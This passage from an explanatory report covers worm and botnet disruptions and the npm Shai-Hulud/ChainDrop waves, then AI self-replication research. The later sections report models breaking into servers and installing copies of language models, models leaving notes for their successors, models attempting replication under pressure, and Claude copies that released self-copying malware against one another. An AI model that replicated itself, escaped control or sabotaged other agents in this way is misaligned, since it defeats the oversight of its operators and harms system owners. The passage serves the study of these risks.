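| Conficker | Yes, through sinkholes | No, it required the authors' signature | Contained but not removed |
| Sality | Yes, through links between hosts | No, programs needed a signature | Isolated but not removed |

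On 31 August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike and its partners acted against Sality, a program first seen in 2003. Sality is a virus by the definitions used here, because its copies attach themselves to other programs. The copies passed the operator's instructions directly from one machine to another. They would run only programs that carried the operator's signature, but they accepted any machine that answered correctly as a member of the network. This allowed CrowdStrike and its partners to replace each copy's contacts with the addresses of sinkholes, and more than 15,000 machines lost touch with the operator, according to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026).

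The computers are still infected, and isolating Sality does not stop it from copying itself, because it spreads through shared folders and removable drives without any instructions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* says that a nonprofit, the Shadowserver Foundation, is working with Internet providers to notify the owners. According to CyberScoop, CrowdStrike said its work had left the botnet impossible to recover. But the operator remains free, and The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* leaves open whether the operator might try to rebuild it.

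Other operations in 2026 divided the work in a similar way. In May, CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver cut all four channels that operators used to command Glassworm, a program aimed at software developers. In *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026), CrowdStrike tells owners to clean the infected machines themselves. In November, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) that agents had removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers. The program, which people are often tricked into downloading, had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Shadowserver was again helping to notify victims.

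American authorities have gone further with home routers, which few owners inspect. In an operation announced in April 2026, the FBI sent commands to thousands of them to undo changes made by Russian military intelligence. The owners did not know beforehand, according to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*. In 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice used a malicious program called Moobot to delete files from infected routers. It also blocked remote access to the routers, a change that owners could undo once they had secured their devices.

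## What changes when a worm spreads through trusted software packages?

Police and security companies could remove Emotet and PlugX only by reaching infected machines one at a time. Defenders can act in one place against a worm that spreads through software packages, because its copies pass through a registry, a central store of packages run by one organization. That organization can withdraw infected packages and cancel the credentials the worm uses to publish more. But it cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded, and the worm may already have stolen many other credentials.

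The main example is Shai-Hulud, a family of worms that appeared in September 2025 and was still infecting packages in October 2026.

### Packages, dependencies and tokens

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are ready-made code that other people maintain. A package that a project relies on is a dependency, and it often has dependencies of its own. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, gives the example of ESLint, a common tool for checking code. ESLint uses file-entry-cache, which uses flat-cache, which uses keyv, and few people with keyv on their machines chose to install it.

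npm, which GitHub owns, is the largest registry of JavaScript packages. One command downloads a package and all its dependencies. Until July 2026, that command also ran any setup scripts they contained, unless the user had turned this off.

A maintainer needs a credential to publish a new version of a package. This is often a token, a string of characters that works like a password and lets an automated build server publish without anyone logging in. Anyone who copies the token can also publish new versions.

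### How the worm spreads

Two national agencies described the cycle in September 2025, in CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) and NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025). In general terms:

1. A developer or a build server installs an infected package, and the worm runs.
2. The worm searches the machine for credentials and sends them to its operator.
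3. If one of them allows publishing, the worm adds itself to other packages that the credential covers and publishes them as new versions.
4. Other people install those versions, and the cycle repeats.

By Spafford's definitions, this worm is partly a virus, since it adds itself to other people's packages and runs when someone installs them. But build servers install packages automatically, so it can keep spreading without anyone deciding to run anything.

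Slammer sent itself to its victims, whereas this worm has to wait for them to fetch it. Suppose people install an infected package v times an hour, a share p of the installations expose a usable publishing credential, and each credential covers m packages. Then each infected package leads to

K = v·p·m

newly infected packages an hour. With 100 installations an hour, one usable credential per 1,000 installations and ten packages per credential, K is 1. In that case the outbreak shrinks if the registry removes infected packages within an hour on average. (The numbers are invented, and real ones vary enormously between packages.)

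### The waves so far

GitHub learned of the first wave on 14 September 2025, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. The second came in late November, about two weeks before npm was due to cancel its oldest type of token. Eriksen thought the attacker wanted one more success before that deadline, as he wrote in *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack*. This report takes the size of the second wave from a secondary account, DefendEdge's *Major Web Attacks*.

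Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes two waves in May 2026 to a group called TeamPCP. The infected npm packages from the first wave were available for about three hours, according to VentureBeat. The worm's source code became public the next day, as Akamai also reports, so anyone could have launched the later waves. The second May wave hit AntV, a set of charting tools, according to TrustedSec's *Shai-Hulud Is Back, and This Time It Ate the Whole Ecosystem*.

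ChainDrop, the August wave, began with the account of the developer who maintained keyv and several related packages. Integrity360 gives one of the later counts of its size. In September, four packages appeared with exactly the same file as the AntV wave 111 days earlier, according to ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026), and Corgea traced their publication times in npm's records. A month later, a variant got into one version of the Tensorlake package and stole credentials, including some for AI services (Cross, *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, 2026). *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026), an overview from 21 October, ends its list of the year's cases with Tensorlake.

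| Date | Wave | Size on npm | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | First Shai-Hulud | More than 500 packages | CISA |
| Late November 2025 | Shai-Hulud 2.0 | 796 packages | DefendEdge |
| 11 May 2026 | Mini Shai-Hulud | 169 packages, 373 versions | Unit 42 |
| 19 May 2026 | AntV | More than 300 packages, 639 versions | TrustedSec and ITPro |
| 4 August 2026 | ChainDrop | 452 packages, 2,251 versions | Integrity360 |
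| 7 September 2026 | Reappearance | 4 packages | Corgea |
| 8 October 2026 | Tensorlake | 1 package | Cross |

### Counting ChainDrop

News reports disagreed about how many npm packages ChainDrop affected. Muncaster (2026) gave a figure of 400 in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, while TechRadar's headline, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, put it at more than 1,300.

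The higher figure is a count of versions. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) refers to "over 1,300 package versions", and TechRadar's own article quotes the security company Aikido as finding 868 packages across 1,381 versions. HOL's *Keyv Supply Chain Attack* gives the same number of versions but only 434 packages, exactly half of 868, so the larger package count probably comes from counting every package twice. Other first-hand analyses, including Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again*, also found a little over 400 packages.

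*ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis from the security company StepSecurity, gives the most detailed early count, listing 444 packages and 2,212 versions published in under four hours. That is about five versions per package, because, according to Likhith, the worm republished old versions of many packages. Unit 42 saw one infected package receive a newer version after six minutes and another 70 minutes later.

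The worm had a presence check on each machine, a lock that kept a second copy from running, according to Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026). It seems to have had no such check for packages. Likhith and Unit 42 report that the worm also quits on computers set to Russian, but Datadog found that the test for this always comes out negative, so the worm keeps running.

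Even the number of packages overstates how many maintainers the worm reached. Of the 433 packages that Likhith attributes to automatic spreading, 363 used one of five name prefixes, including 141 under ServiceTitan's, so a few stolen credentials could account for most of the outbreak.

### Downloads are not infections

Many reports said that the affected packages had two billion downloads a month. NewMaxx (2026), in *Catch-Up Bulletin, June 23 to August 28, 2026*, points out that this total counts many installs more than once. Someone who installs file-entry-cache also downloads flat-cache and keyv, which adds three to the total. Build servers may download the same package many times a day. Cycode calls downloads "a measure of reach, not of compromised hosts".

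The infected version of keyv was npm's default for only about 100 minutes. At keyv's usual rate of 154 million downloads a week, people would have downloaded the package about 1.5 million times in that period. That number is much higher than the likely number of infections from keyv, because many projects accept only updates within the version series they already use, and the infected version, 6.0.0, started a new series.

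StepSecurity looked for infections in about 44,000 public build jobs from an eight-hour period. Excluding StepSecurity's own tests, ten jobs had contacted the worm's server, all from one project, Backstage. Backstage kept a list of approved versions, but these jobs tested a fresh installation and deliberately ignored the list. Likhith found no evidence that the worm obtained lasting credentials there. The jobs held only a temporary token, so although the worm ran, it probably had no way to spread further.

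Unit 42 detected ChainDrop running in ten separate environments. Both companies could see only machines that used their products, so the total is unknown, but it was probably a tiny fraction of the downloads.

### What a registry can stop

npm began removing ChainDrop's packages at 10:39 UTC, 64 minutes after the infected keyv appeared. It restored the earlier version of keyv about half an hour later. By 18:10 it had replaced all 11 packages from the initial attack, but at least two of those infected later were still on offer as the latest version.

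An earlier response might have been possible. Datadog found a comment posted from the maintainer's account at 09:08, 27 minutes before keyv's release. The comment warned of unexpected code and told people not to publish until someone had investigated. It is not clear who wrote it.

A worm in a software package has to wait for people to install it, so removing infected packages after an hour can still prevent many infections. The same delay would have been far too long against Slammer.

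In September 2025 the npm registry removed the infected packages and blocked uploads that matched the worm. VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* reports that on 19 May 2026 npm also cancelled every token that could publish without a second login step, whether or not it had been stolen. Some automated releases stopped working until maintainers replaced their tokens.

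In the model above, that reset cut p sharply for every package at once, which no defender could have done against Conficker. The effect did not last. Datadog found that ChainDrop's method of spreading with stolen npm tokens required the same type of token that had been reset, so maintainers had presumably created new ones in the 11 weeks between the reset and ChainDrop.

### What remains after the packages are gone

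Withdrawing a package does not help machines that have already run it. Unit 42 warns that infected versions also remain in companies' caches and private mirrors. A project's lockfile, which records the exact version of each dependency, can continue to specify an infected one.

ChainDrop also planted copies of itself in projects' source code, set to run when a developer opened the project in a popular code editor or an AI coding tool. Marinho points out that this could infect someone who had downloaded the project only to investigate the attack. Unit 42 found that the worm ran only when the project was opened in the code editor, not the AI tool, in the version it examined.

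Some victims can reinfect themselves. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes cases, handled by the security company Sygnia, in which firms had published infected packages and also used them internally. Reinstalling those packages on a rebuilt system could bring the worm back. Sygnia advises such firms to rebuild the systems that produce their software from trusted sources, because deleting the bad package is not enough.

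Stolen credentials can outlast every copy of the worm. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that an attacker who keeps some tokens in reserve can start a new wave weeks or months later. The credentials may also give access to cloud accounts and private code, which npm does not control.

Defenders contained Conficker by taking over its operator's server addresses, but this is harder with ChainDrop. Its copies looked up the current address in a record on the Ethereum blockchain that only the operator could change. On the day of the outbreak, the operator switched to a new address with a single transaction, and within about 19 hours Unit 42 saw traffic between that address and victims on four continents. Defenders can read the record and block each new address, but they cannot stop the operator from adding another. Even blocking every address would not stop the spread,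 because a copy with a stolen token can publish packages without contacting the operator.

### When cancelling a credential triggers a deletion

Responders normally cancel stolen credentials first. Some versions of Shai-Hulud reportedly contain code that deletes the owner's files when this happens. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, describes such code in the first of the May waves, and TrustedSec reports a similar mechanism in the AntV wave. Cross reports that in the Tensorlake case, cancelling a stolen GitHub token deletes the user's entire home directory, but this is a news report, not a first-hand analysis of the code. It is unclear how many people, if any, have lost files this way.

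The evidence from ChainDrop is more detailed but contradictory. The worm contained a monitoring program that would check once a minute whether GitHub still accepted a stolen token. If GitHub rejected the token, the program would run a command supplied by the operator, which might delete files or do something else. The program would stop by itself after 24 hours.

Likhith and Marinho wrote that the worm installs this monitoring program. Unit 42 found the installer in the code but nothing that would start it, and Datadog also lists the program as dormant. Unit 42's account is the most specific, so the program probably did not run in the version Unit 42 examined. Datadog also found no built-in code for deleting files. But ChainDrop would run any code that its operator's server returned, so the operator could have deleted files without the monitoring program.

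Marinho recommends a different order of response:

1. Disconnect the infected machine from the network, but leave it running.
2. Save the evidence.
3. Remove the monitoring program and the worm.
4. Cancel the credentials, starting with the npm token.

He also advises rebuilding any machine on which the worm is known to have run.

Disconnecting is safe because the program reacts only to a rejection, and a disconnected machine gets no answer at all.

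The disadvantage is that the operator can keep using the stolen credentials in the meantime. By Marinho's own reasoning, an owner could cancel them once every infected machine was offline, as long as each stayed offline until it was cleaned. That requires finding all the infected machines, which may be difficult in a large company.

A registry cannot disconnect its users' machines before it cancels their tokens. This would not have mattered for npm in ChainDrop, because the monitoring program tested only GitHub tokens. The choice would be harder for GitHub, which in June 2026 introduced a tool that lets large organizations cancel all of a user's credentials at once. Using that tool before disconnecting the user's machines could trigger a working version of the monitor.

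Even a dormant mechanism slows the response, because responders have to rule it out before they do what they would otherwise do first.

### New rules for publishing and installing

GitHub announced its first plan during the September 2025 wave. Under the plan, developers could publish only by logging in with a second step, by using a token that lasts seven days, or by "trusted publishing", in which npm accepts a release directly from a project's build system, so there is no long-lived token to steal. The token limit ended up looser. 4n6 Beat's *npm classic tokens are over* reports that new publishing tokens last seven days by default but can last up to 90.

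In July 2026 GitHub listed further changes, and npm introduced scanning of new packages. The table includes the scanning and the main changes GitHub listed.

| Change | Introduced | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Approval with a second login step before a release becomes public | May 2026 | Maintainers who choose it |
| 72-hour block on publishing after a change of email address or use of a recovery code | June 2026 | High-impact accounts |
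| No setup scripts from dependencies without permission | July 2026 | Users of npm version 12 |
| Three-day wait before GitHub's update tool proposes a new release | July 2026 | Users of that tool, by default |
| Malware scan before a new version becomes available | July 2026 | All new versions |

Other registries and tools had acted earlier. According to Stéphane Robert's blog, pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, blocked setup scripts in January 2025 and made a 24-hour wait the default in April 2026. PyPI, the Python package registry, has offered trusted publishing since 2023.

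There is little evidence yet of how well npm's rules work, and some of it is discouraging. GitHub (2026) told developers in June that npm version 12 would block setup scripts by default, and released it on 8 July. ChainDrop spread through setup scripts less than four weeks later. The new default protected only people who had already upgraded. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GitHub is also phasing out tokens that bypass the second login step, the type ChainDrop used.

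Trusted publishing did not prevent the initial attack either. The attacker controlled the maintainer's GitHub account, changed the source code there and let the project's build system publish the result. The infected packages therefore carried valid certificates of origin. As Likhith notes, these certificates prove which code the system built, but not that the maintainer approved it.

In September, the scanning missed a file that researchers had identified in May. Eriksen, whose company found it, told ITPro that recognizing an exact copy is "a lookup, not a hard problem". npm replaced the four packages about four hours and 25 minutes after they appeared.

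The September and October cases were far smaller than ChainDrop. The rules may be helping, but two cases are too few to tell, and the difference could equally be chance, since an outbreak stays small if none of the first victims holds a useful credential.

Waiting before installing new versions looks more promising. In the May, August and September waves, npm removed most of the infected versions within hours, so a one-day wait would have protected most users, and a three-day wait nearly all of them. The worm must be found during the wait, but automated scanners can do that without any user installing it. StepSecurity's system flagged ChainDrop's packages within minutes of publication. Waiting would not stop copies planted in source code. It could also delay urgent fixes, so GitHub's update tool exempts security updates from the wait.

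## How far does the evidence from worms apply to other self-replicators?

The spread model applies to anything that copies itself, because any population grows while copies appear faster than they disappear. The speed of worms is a poorer guide to other self-replicators, because a worm can copy itself in a fraction of a second and the computer it needs already exists. The record of failed limits is also hard to apply elsewhere, since most people who wrote those limits wanted their worms to spread.

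### Writers who argue from worms

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that messages on a network can replicate out of control, but that at worst they disable computers or the network. He feared that self-copying robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines could also replicate out of control, and do much greater damage in the physical world.

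More recent writers compare worms with AI. A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. If the model can issue commands to a computer, it could in principle copy both to another machine and start them there. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, argues that a small model spreading between household devices would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about models that spread between servers.

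Some worms have depended on a central point where they could be disrupted. Slammer had no such point, and it took years to disappear, but WannaCry's copies all checked one web address, the PlugX variant's copies all contacted one server, and Shai-Hulud's copies pass through a registry. An AI replicator might have a similar weakness. In some of the tests by Air and colleagues, the model downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, although it could have copied them from its own host. If a replicator depended on such a library, the library could slow it by withdrawing the file.

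### What the designers wanted

Stuxnet's developers loosened its limits on spreading, and Code Red's author allowed it to start again every month, so their worms provide little evidence of how often a careful designer would fail to contain a self-replicator. The worm that ran out of control at Xerox PARC is better evidence, because its creators wanted it to be small and had prepared for trouble. The Morris worm is also useful evidence, because Morris wanted it to spread widely but apparently didn't want it to overload its hosts.

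Two cases from the 1980s are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that testing a few copies is not enough. Such a test would have missed most of the faults in Morris's check. A designer today could simulate thousands of hosts before release. A simulation might have caught those faults, but it would probably have missed the corrupted program that Shoch and Hupp suspected at PARC unless somebody had thought to include it.

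### Identical hosts and software diversity

A worm can spread widely only if many hosts share a weakness. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building diverse computer systems*, pointed out that diversity makes biological systems robust and that computers lack it. They proposed randomizing details of a program without changing what it is supposed to do. For example, if every machine keeps a program's data at a different place in memory, an attack that relies on one place will fail on most machines.

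In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) blamed the lack of diversity on Microsoft's dominance, which they considered a security risk in itself. Geer's follow-up article, *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003), compared the situation to farming, where growing a single crop takes ever more energy and fertilizer. In *Diversity as a Defense Strategy in Information Systems*, Bain, Faatz and colleagues point out that when most computers run one of a few systems, attackers can concentrate on those, and a single successful method works on a very large number of machines.

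The spread model can be used to estimate roughly how much software diversity would help. Suppose the 75,000 hosts vulnerable to Slammer had been split evenly among ten kinds of software, and the worm could attack only one kind. K would have fallen to a tenth, and the doubling time would have risen from 10 seconds to 100. The worm would still have infected half of its 7,500 hosts in about 21 minutes, before most operators had blocked anything. Diversity would have spared nine hosts in ten, but defenders would have had too little time to save many of the others.

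Critics questioned whether software monocultures existed at all, and the introduction to Geer's article mentions heated discussion of the point. Two computers with the same operating system can differ in version, settings and patches. Critics also argued that an attacker can prepare for more than one system. Morris did so for two kinds of computer, though Ohio State escaped because it had neither. Their other objection was that diversity adds work and risk, because an organization with ten systems has to patch all ten, and an intruder who needs only one way in has more to choose from.

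Randomization avoids much of this expense because everyone can still buy the same program. Microsoft announced in March 2006 that it would add a form of it to Windows Vista. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer felt vindicated by Microsoft's plans but insisted that the underlying risk had not changed. Randomization does not protect against weak passwords, infected USB drives or stolen publishing tokens, which Conficker and Shai-Hulud used.

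AI could make some kinds of diversity among devices less protective. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with nine billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Someone writing an ordinary worm has to prepare for each type in advance. But the test measured only installation, and a replicator has to get into a device before it can install anything.

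### The cost of making a copy

A physical replicator has to build its own host. Let M be its mass, e the energy needed to turn a kilogram of raw material into finished parts, and P the power it can collect. It cannot copy itself in less than

T = M·e / P

A hypothetical machine that weighs one tonne, needs 100 megajoules per kilogram to build and collects 10 kilowatts would take at least ten million seconds, or about 116 days, to copy itself. Going from one machine to 75,000 would take about five years, compared with less than three minutes for Slammer. Physical replication can also be fast. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes in good conditions, because a very small replicator needs little material and can collect a lot of energy for its size.

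The defenses also differ. An administrator can patch a computer so that a worm can no longer use it, often remotely and within seconds. Defenders have no similar way to make ore or sunlight unusable, so they would have to find the machines and disable them, or cut off something they need. One-tonne machines would be easy to see, and defenders would have years to act. They might have neither advantage against microscopic machines.

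AI replicators fall in between. They use existing computers, but the largest model that Air and colleagues copied had about 119 gigabytes of weights, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert objected that copying a full language model is "not like copying a small worm". Skeptics also told Live Science that such transfers would generate a lot of suspicious traffic on a monitored network. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people run AI models. Their replicator also needed servers with powerful graphics processors (GPUs), and only a small fraction of the servers on the Internet have these so far.

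Smaller models would have many more potential hosts but would work slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. If the number of copies doubled every three days when none were removed, the outbreak would shrink only if owners removed copies in less than 4.3 days on average. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, and the owner of an infected television box might never notice. So a slow replicator could still spread, though it would take about two months to go from one device to a million even if no copies were removed.

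### Do worms evolve?

Evolution by natural selection requires changes that pass from copy to copy and affect how well the copies spread. Worms have produced few such changes by accident. Networks check data for transmission errors, and a random change is far more likely to break a program than to improve it. At PARC, Shoch and Hupp suspected that corruption had made copies of their worm crash.

People wrote nearly all the important new worm versions, including the five versions of Conficker and the later Shai-Hulud waves. Selection could still act on them, and it favored the damaged version of WannaCry over the original. People deliberately altered many of the WannaCry versions that Sophos counted, though accidental damage may have produced some of them.

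The clearest accidental changes to worms happen when a virus that infects program files infects a worm's file. The worm then carries the virus to new hosts. Bitdefender, an antivirus company, reported in 2012 that it had found about 40,000 such combinations among ten million infected files, or 0.4%. We can't tell from a count of files how often the combinations spread, or whether the virus ever helped the worm.

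*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that an AI agent that copies the file with its weights also replicates without Darwinian evolution, because the copy is perfect. The study therefore explores a different method, using tiny models with 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. Each model has to write out the code and training material that a program then uses to train its offspring. This follows the mathematician John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, which uses a description of itself both as building instructions and as something to copy into the offspring.

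But AI copies can inherit notes as well as weights. In Anthropic's tests, small models left notes for later copies of themselves. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that success at setting up a model on a device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The copies improved without anyone rewriting the program, which no worm described so far could do.

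### Tests of AI systems copying themselves

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of tests measuring the skills an AI system would need to replicate on its own. The tests cover obtaining the model's weights, getting money or computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping them running. They took place in isolated environments with simulated outside services. The best model scored above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, where a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. This standard is generous because a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts has about an even chance of at least one success in ten.

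The models did well at renting computers but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. AISI tested these skills separately and did not claim that a model with all of them could replicate from start to finish. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who developed the tests, concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. Air and colleagues report that AISI's measure of self-replication skills rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI noted that the improvement had appeared only in controlled, simplified environments.

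In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested the whole process by telling models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working language model on it. The table includes refusals, which the published success rates leave out.

| Model told to do the task | Runs that produced a working copy | Share of all runs | Share without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
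| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 40 | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 82 | 15% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 124 | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 59 | 27% | 33% |

Only the Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

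Some copies made further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single initial instruction. The larger Qwen model was less reliable over successive copies, with success rates of 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. To replace itself before someone removed it, a copy would have to attack about 17 suitable servers at a 6% success rate, or about three at 33%.

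Finding those servers could be the hardest part, but the study did not test it because the researchers gave the models each target's name. Each server had one easily exploited flaw, no further defenses, stored login details and enough computing power to run the model. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real servers rarely meet all these conditions.

Anthropic's tests in October 2026 used cheaper hardware. In one, researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters among 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the model produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. At that rate, a 1,000-token plan would take 43 minutes.

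In a separate experiment, a larger model, GLM-5.2, spread to all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. Smaller models managed individual steps but could not complete the full sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, a software executive quoted by Nolan, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software had started the AI programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target devices required no password. The lack of passwords is a serious limitation, and the researchers described the results as an upper bound. The instruction to spread matters less, because anyone releasing an AI worm on purpose would give the same one.

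Whether a model would copy itself without being told to is a separate question. Air and colleagues write that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, but they cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of computers. In an Anthropic experiment that SecurityWeek describes, three copies of a Claude model had to rewrite the same software in different programming languages, without initially knowing about one another. They came to treat one another as obstacles and released malware that copied itself but not the model.

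### Worms that use a language model

Researchers have built several worms that use language models. Air and colleagues describe one from 2024, a piece of text that made AI-powered applications pass the text on to others. It spread instructions without copying the models. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, June 2026) reports on a cheap experimental worm that used AI to make decisions normally left to human hackers. Zhou and Freeman mention an earlier experiment in which AI agents broke into machines in a GPU cluster and copied model weights to them.

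All of these were laboratory demonstrations. Nobody seems to have documented an outbreak outside a laboratory of a worm that carried its own language model. Saxton quotes Anthropic's researchers as writing in October 2026, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". That month, the Tensorlake worm stole credentials for AI services, which could let its operator run models at the victims' expense, but it spread through ordinary code.
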